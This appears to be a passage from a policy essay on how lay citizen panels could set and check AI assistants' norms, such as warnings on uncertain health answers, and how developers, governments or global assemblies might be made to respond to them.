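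Evidence is mixed on how far training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice and facing a dilemma are different tasks. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits.

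If the same holds for a norm about uncertainty, the developer should train the model on the panel's reasons as well as its rule. The training material could include the nurse's and the driver's different reasons for signing the sentence. This would be another reason for the panel's report to record why members agreed. The developer would also need to be cautious about the three test prompts, because a model trained on many questions about loose tablets and twisted ankles could pass them and learn little else.

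Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), also from Anthropic, is more pessimistic. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some kinds of training may carry over well even if most do not. A norm learned from short typed questions might therefore not hold when the assistant speaks aloud, answers in Welsh or orders a repeat prescription for someone, so a developer should test each of these separately.

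The tests also have to count both missing and needless warnings. Suppose the developer tries 200 health questions on which the model is unreliable and 200 that it knows well. If the model warns on 170 of the unreliable ones and 30 of the others, it gives 85% of the warnings it should and adds a needless one to 15% of its reliable answers. A model that warned every time would get 100% on the unreliable questions, so a developer that published only that figure could claim success for the behaviour the panel wanted to avoid.

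### Taking the draft back to the panel

Good results on these tests show that the model follows the draft, but not that the draft says what the panel meant. OpenAI concedes that checking this would require "going back to ask humans directly about the proposed change" and about its effects on the model. This should be easier with a lay panel than with a thousand people who never met, because 14 people wrote the sentence together and could come back for a day.

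In the morning, members would read the draft, with the developer's decisions in italics, and say which of those decisions they accept. In the afternoon, they would read the trained model's answers to 20 prompts. Each member would mark every answer as "what we meant" or "not what we meant", privately and before any discussion. The panel would write half the prompts in advance, and an independent researcher would take the rest from real users' questions, with names and personal details removed. The developer would not choose any prompts, because it knows which ones its model handles well.

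A simple agreement score is the share of marks that are favourable:

agreement score = marks of "what we meant" / all marks

If 14 members each mark 20 answers, there are 280 marks. If 210 are favourable, the score is 75%. That score is hard to interpret without a comparison, so the organisers should mix in the old model's answers to the same prompts without saying which model wrote which. If the old model gets 168 favourable marks, or 60%, the training seems to have helped. With only 20 prompts, though, a gap of 15 percentage points could be due to the choice of prompts.

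The score doesn't show what went wrong with the other answers. For that, the researcher would separately judge whether each of the new model's answers follows the draft rule. The results might look like this:

| Does the answer follow the draft? | What most members think | Answers | Favourable marks | What probably needs fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It is what we meant | 13 | 174 of 182 | Nothing |
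| Yes | It is not what we meant | 3 | 14 of 42 | The rule |
| No | It is not what we meant | 3 | 12 of 42 | The training |
| No | It is what we meant | 1 | 10 of 14 | The rule |

Suppose the answer about the twisted ankle is one of the three that follow the draft but displease most members. The assistant estimated when the user could run again and left out the warning, as the draft allows. The driver is satisfied, but most of the others say they never meant to let users turn warnings off. Training the model more on the same draft would make it follow the draft more reliably and move it further from what the panel wanted. The developer needs to change the exception or give the rule a higher rank.

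A seven-to-seven split over an answer suggests that the panel's members never agreed on this case and that their original sentence hid the disagreement. New wording won't fix that unless they reopen the discussion, though they might agree to let users choose a setting.

Members may also misremember what they meant, especially if months have passed. Some will mark an answer down because they have changed their minds since seeing how the assistant behaves. The form could therefore include separate questions on whether the answer is what the panel meant and whether the member wants it now. If the two are combined, the developer can't tell whether it misread the report or members changed their minds.

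The developer could use the marked answers to check later models without reconvening the panel each time, as long as the independent researcher kept some of the prompts secret. If engineers had all 20, they could train a model to pass them all, and it might still add a needless warning when asked a new question about a sticking plaster.

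## Who has to answer the panel's report

Nothing in the method stops the developer in the worked example from bringing its trained model back to the panel, hearing that three of the answers were not what the members meant, and leaving the rule as it was. A lay panel can't make anyone act, so its report has only the force that a parliament, a company or a law gives it.

### What Danish panels changed

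The Danish Board of Technology sent its panels' reports to parliament and the press, but politicians had no duty to follow them or even to reply. Sometimes they acted anyway. After the first lay conference, in 1987, parliament followed the panel's recommendation not to fund gene technology on animals in a national research programme. After a conference in 1989, it decided against irradiating food, except for dry spices. In 1992 Denmark banned employers from requiring blood tests of job applicants, which Heierbacher attributes "partly" to a conference.

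The 1987 decision is the best known, but it can't be credited to the panel alone. *Denmark* (Toft, 1996), an article on the country's gene technology policy, records that a 1986 law had already imposed a virtual ban on releasing genetically modified organisms, after a heated public debate. The panel was therefore advising politicians who were already wary of the technology. The law didn't cover research funding, though, so the panel may still have made the difference in the decision about animals. Showing that it did would require evidence that parliament had planned to fund the research until it heard from the panel.

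The Danish Board of Technology's statements about influence need the same care. In its printed report on the 1995 gene therapy conference, the Board credited the panel with having contributed to parliament's "upcoming decisions" before parliament had made them.

Members of parliament were less impressed. In a survey that Heierbacher cites, 75% of them knew about consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. Yet only 13% of those who knew about the conferences thought that they sometimes led to debates, laws or other initiatives. Part of the trouble was that reports often arrived years before parliament took up a subject, or a few months after it had decided. Parliament also rarely asked for the studies.

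Joss (1998) also surveyed and interviewed members of parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*. He concludes that lay participation should help representative institutions assess technology, not replace them, and that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate. This makes sense, because the panel disbands after its report, while a trade union or a patients' group can keep raising a recommendation for years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates on randomly chosen citizens and neglects more enduring publics.

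A panel's influence also depends on the political system. *Deliberative innovation to different effect* (Dryzek and Tucker, 2008) compares consensus conferences on genetically modified food in three countries. In Denmark, where policymaking actively includes outside groups, the conference helped to integrate different views. In France, where policymaking excludes them, the conference was a tool for managing the issue, and in the United States it was a tool for advocacy. A panel commissioned by an AI developer is probably most like the French one, because the developer controls both the consultation and the decision.

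Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, argue against judging consensus conferences by their policy impact alone, since the Danish search for consensus has also been a way of building a nation. A company would struggle to defend its own conferences this way, because someone who keeps getting needless warnings gains nothing from the developer having once held a conference about them.

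### An experiment on ignored advice

Even a panel with little influence might make a decision easier to accept. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) tested this in *Scaling Up?* with 1,309 adults in Ireland, where about two-thirds of voters had heard of the national citizens' assembly. Each participant said whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, which would replace most other benefits and be funded by higher taxes.

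Participants then read one of several invented accounts of how the country decided. In a third of cases there was no mini-public. In another third, a mini-public sided with the participant, and in the rest it recommended the opposite. Parliament or a referendum then made the final decision, which always went against the participant. Participants rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result, on scales from 0 to 10.

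| Feature of the process | Change in perceived fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A mini-public whose recommendation prevailed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| A mini-public whose recommendation failed | +0.45 | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |
| A referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

When the final decision went against its recommendation, a mini-public still made the process seem fairer, but only about half as much as when the decision followed it, and it didn't make people measurably more willing to accept the result. The mini-public's effect didn't detectably depend on whether parliament or the voters made the final decision. But a referendum made the process seem fairer and the result easier to accept, even when the voters overturned the recommendation. A company might therefore make an unpopular rejection of a panel's recommendation easier to accept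 by letting its users vote on it.

Because the decision went against every participant, the mini-public had always disagreed with the participant when its advice was followed, and agreed when it was not. Some of the difference may therefore come from learning that informed citizens took the other side, rather than from seeing their advice followed. Germann and colleagues did check whether people had simply changed their minds about basic income, and found that they did so about equally often in every version.

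The benefits also appeared only among people with little trust in politicians. If the same holds for companies, a panel would most improve a developer's standing among people who distrust the developer, provided they heard about the panel. That may be a lot to expect, since 22% of the participants couldn't correctly recall whether a mini-public had taken part in the process they had just read about.

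If a company consults a panel and rejects its advice once, it seems to lose much of the goodwill it gained by asking, but not to end up worse off than if it had never asked. Repeated refusals could be different, and Germann and colleagues warn of a possible backlash. They mention the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, where the government rejected 53% of the recommendations and watered down or otherwise modified another 37%, leaving about one in ten intact.

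No one had tested what happens when the authorities carry out only part of a recommendation or never respond, though these may be the most common outcomes at a company. The experiment also can't show whether giving reasons, as OpenAI did for the two proposals it declined in 2025, softens a refusal. It concerned a government, whereas people who dislike a company's decision can switch to another assistant, which might make them more forgiving or quicker to leave.

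### A company that may ignore the panel or must reply

At present a developer can commission a panel, read its report and say nothing. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* criticises OpenAI on these grounds, arguing that the people it funded to work on public input had a purely advisory role, that power stayed with the company, and that the result looked like "market research masquerading as a public good". The programme funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants in 2023, to develop ways of consulting the public. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised it, says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, that the work never came close to what the company's reach could support.

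The arrangement's one real advantage is that the developer can adopt a recommendation within a month, without asking anyone's permission. But if the developer doesn't respond, the panel can't tell whether the engineers are still working on its rule or nobody read it.

A duty to reply would fix that with little effort. Before the panel met, the developer would sign a contract to answer every recommendation in public within, say, 90 days. It would say whether it adopts, changes or declines each one, give its reasons, and name a date by which its models should follow the ones it accepts. The reply should come from whoever approves the model specification, because a public relations department can't commit the engineers to changes.

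The developer could still refuse, but it would have to explain why to people who know the subject. If it rejected the 90% threshold for health answers on the grounds that the model can't measure its own confidence, the independent researcher could check that claim. The recommendations it adapted would need the closest reading. A developer that followed the French government's example could say it had adopted or adapted 47% of the report, so the panel should have a right to say whether it still recognises each adapted version.

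Somebody also has to act if the reply never comes. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) makes this point about a safety standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up with their own money. The companies modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin argues that the stockbrokers' organisation works only because a federal agency oversees it, and that the AI companies' version has no such overseer. She is writing about AI regulation, not how assistants talk, but a promise to answer a panel has the same weakness. The organiser could hold back part of the budget until the reply appears, though a large developer would hardly notice the money.

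### A condition of government contracts

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving citizens more power over model behaviour through a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three model constitutions but not write them. AI developers, research organisations and members of the public could submit candidates, though a public submission would need 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

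A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would screen the candidate constitutions for risks and test how models trained on each one perform. It could also reconvene the council if advances in AI made a constitution inadequate. Frazier doesn't say who would pay, but presumably the government would. Developers could refuse by giving up the contracts. He expects few to refuse, and thinks that large firms and other buyers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

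Of these arrangements, only this one attaches a definite consequence to refusing. But developers could still train one model for the government and another for everybody else, which Frazier explicitly allows. The council would also be choosing between whole documents, so if all the strong candidates came from developers, members who disliked how each one handled uncertainty would have to accept one anyway, at least until a later council amended it. A consensus conference could help by writing the passage on uncertainty for a research organisation's submission.

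### An independent assembly

Other proposals would give the work to neither companies nor national governments, and most do not address how a model should behave. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity to help slow the development of the most powerful systems. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

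They compare the race between AI developers to a stag hunt. A party of hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at their post, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. All of them would prefer the stag, so they give up only if they stop trusting one another. Put as a formula, a hunter should stay if

*P*(all the others stay) > value of a hare / value of a share in the stag

If a share in the stag is worth three hares, the hunter needs more than a one-in-three chance that everyone else will stay. If five others are each 80% likely to stay, that chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is just too low, so the hunter should leave. At 90% each it is 59%, and the hunter should stay. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why Landemore and Tang think assurance could work without coercion. They say assurance would require verification and a witness all sides believe.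 Evaluators hired by the developers and applying the developers' own risk thresholds wouldn't convince a rival government.

A citizens' assembly might be more believable because its members have no stake in who wins. To stay independent, it would need money that no single developer or government controls. Its judgement would bind developers and governments only if they had agreed to that. Its members couldn't inspect a data centre in another country, so they would depend on the evaluators for the facts, just as a lay panel depends on its witnesses.

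Landemore's August proposal deals more directly with norms for AI models. AI companies would first use their own assistants to ask hundreds of millions of people what the technology should do and never do. Online discussions would then test the results, and citizens' assemblies in every country would feed into a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the text. Companies would provide the infrastructure for the first stage, governments would help fund the national assemblies, and the United Nations would be the natural body to convene the global one. The result would be a global constitution for AI that covers how systems should behave and who should govern them. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it would have moral weight but no court to enforce it.

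Landemore accepts that the early drafts would have limited legitimacy. She cites an investigation by The Economist which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. A model that summarised the world's answers might therefore shift them towards its own. Her proposal would have the same problem as a panel whose sponsor writes its charge, on a much larger scale.

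Fortune (2023) published an earlier plan in which the United Nations would commission the deliberation and separate groups would design it, with a balance between richer and poorer countries. The Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to bring community assemblies into international AI governance. Democracy Without Borders reports that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have also proposed that a worldwide citizens' assembly replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. That would be the strongest arrangement for model behaviour, because the citizens would answer recommendations themselves instead of waiting for a response, but OpenAI would have to agree to it.

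| Arrangement | Subject | Who decides | Who pays | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company panel with no duty to reply | Model behaviour | The company | The company | The company, in silence |
| Company panel with a duty to reply | Model behaviour | The company | The company | The company, with published reasons |
| Frazier's council | Model behaviour | 100 citizens, from candidates that others write | Presumably the federal government | Any developer that gives up the contracts |
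| Landemore's global constitution | Model behaviour and governance | A global assembly, after earlier rounds | Companies at first, then also governments | Anyone, at a cost to their reputation |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | The pace of AI | Citizens judge, but developers and governments act | A funder independent of both | Developers and governments, unless they have agreed to be bound |

### Mandate, borders and safety

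Nobody elects the 15 members of a lay panel, and Germann and colleagues point out that the public has no formal way to hold members of a mini-public to account. The staff who write model specifications are unelected too, which is the usual reply to this objection, but it shows only that a panel would be no worse. The more power a panel has, the more it needs a mandate. A panel that gives advice needs little more of a mandate than an expert witness does, but Frazier's council would set conditions for public contracts, so it should be authorised by law. The public may agree, since Germann and colleagues cite survey evidence suggesting that citizens want mini-publics' recommendations to be non-binding.

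All users could vote instead, and the Irish results suggest that people would find this fairer. But Frazier recalls that Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, and that the effort failed because turnout was low.

The objection about borders is harder to answer. A panel in Leeds could change how an assistant talks to people in Lagos, who had no seat on it. Frazier treats the spread of his council's standards beyond government as an advantage, but users outside the United States might reasonably call it rule by foreigners. They already live with rules written by a few employees of American companies, so a panel wouldn't create the problem. But it could make the rules look more democratic than they are for people outside the panel's country.

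For many norms, the developer can limit the damage by making a panel's conclusion the default only in the country where the panel sat. How often an assistant warns about doubt could differ between Britain and Nigeria without harming anyone. Landemore would publish results by region, because she expects people in the West to put more weight on individual privacy, and people in Africa and India to care more about development and control over their own data. National defaults don't work for a norm whose effects cross borders. If one country's panel let an assistant help with computer break-ins, the victims could be anywhere, so panels from several countries would have to agree before the developer relaxed such a rule.

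Some safety rules may not be open to public choice. A developer shouldn't start helping people make biological weapons because a panel found its refusals patronising, and 15 lay people can't diagnose a technical failure during an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests instead that citizens set the limits of emergency action in advance, so that officials can respond quickly within them, and that an assembly later review whether the institutions acted legitimately.

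The developer could use "safety" as a label for anything it would rather not discuss. It should therefore publish its list of closed questions, with a reason for each, before it recruits the lay panel, and the oversight panel should be able to reopen any that were closed for commercial reasons. Even on a closed question, the lay panel could ask for a stricter rule. It could also say how many harmless requests it would let the assistant refuse in order to stop one dangerous answer.
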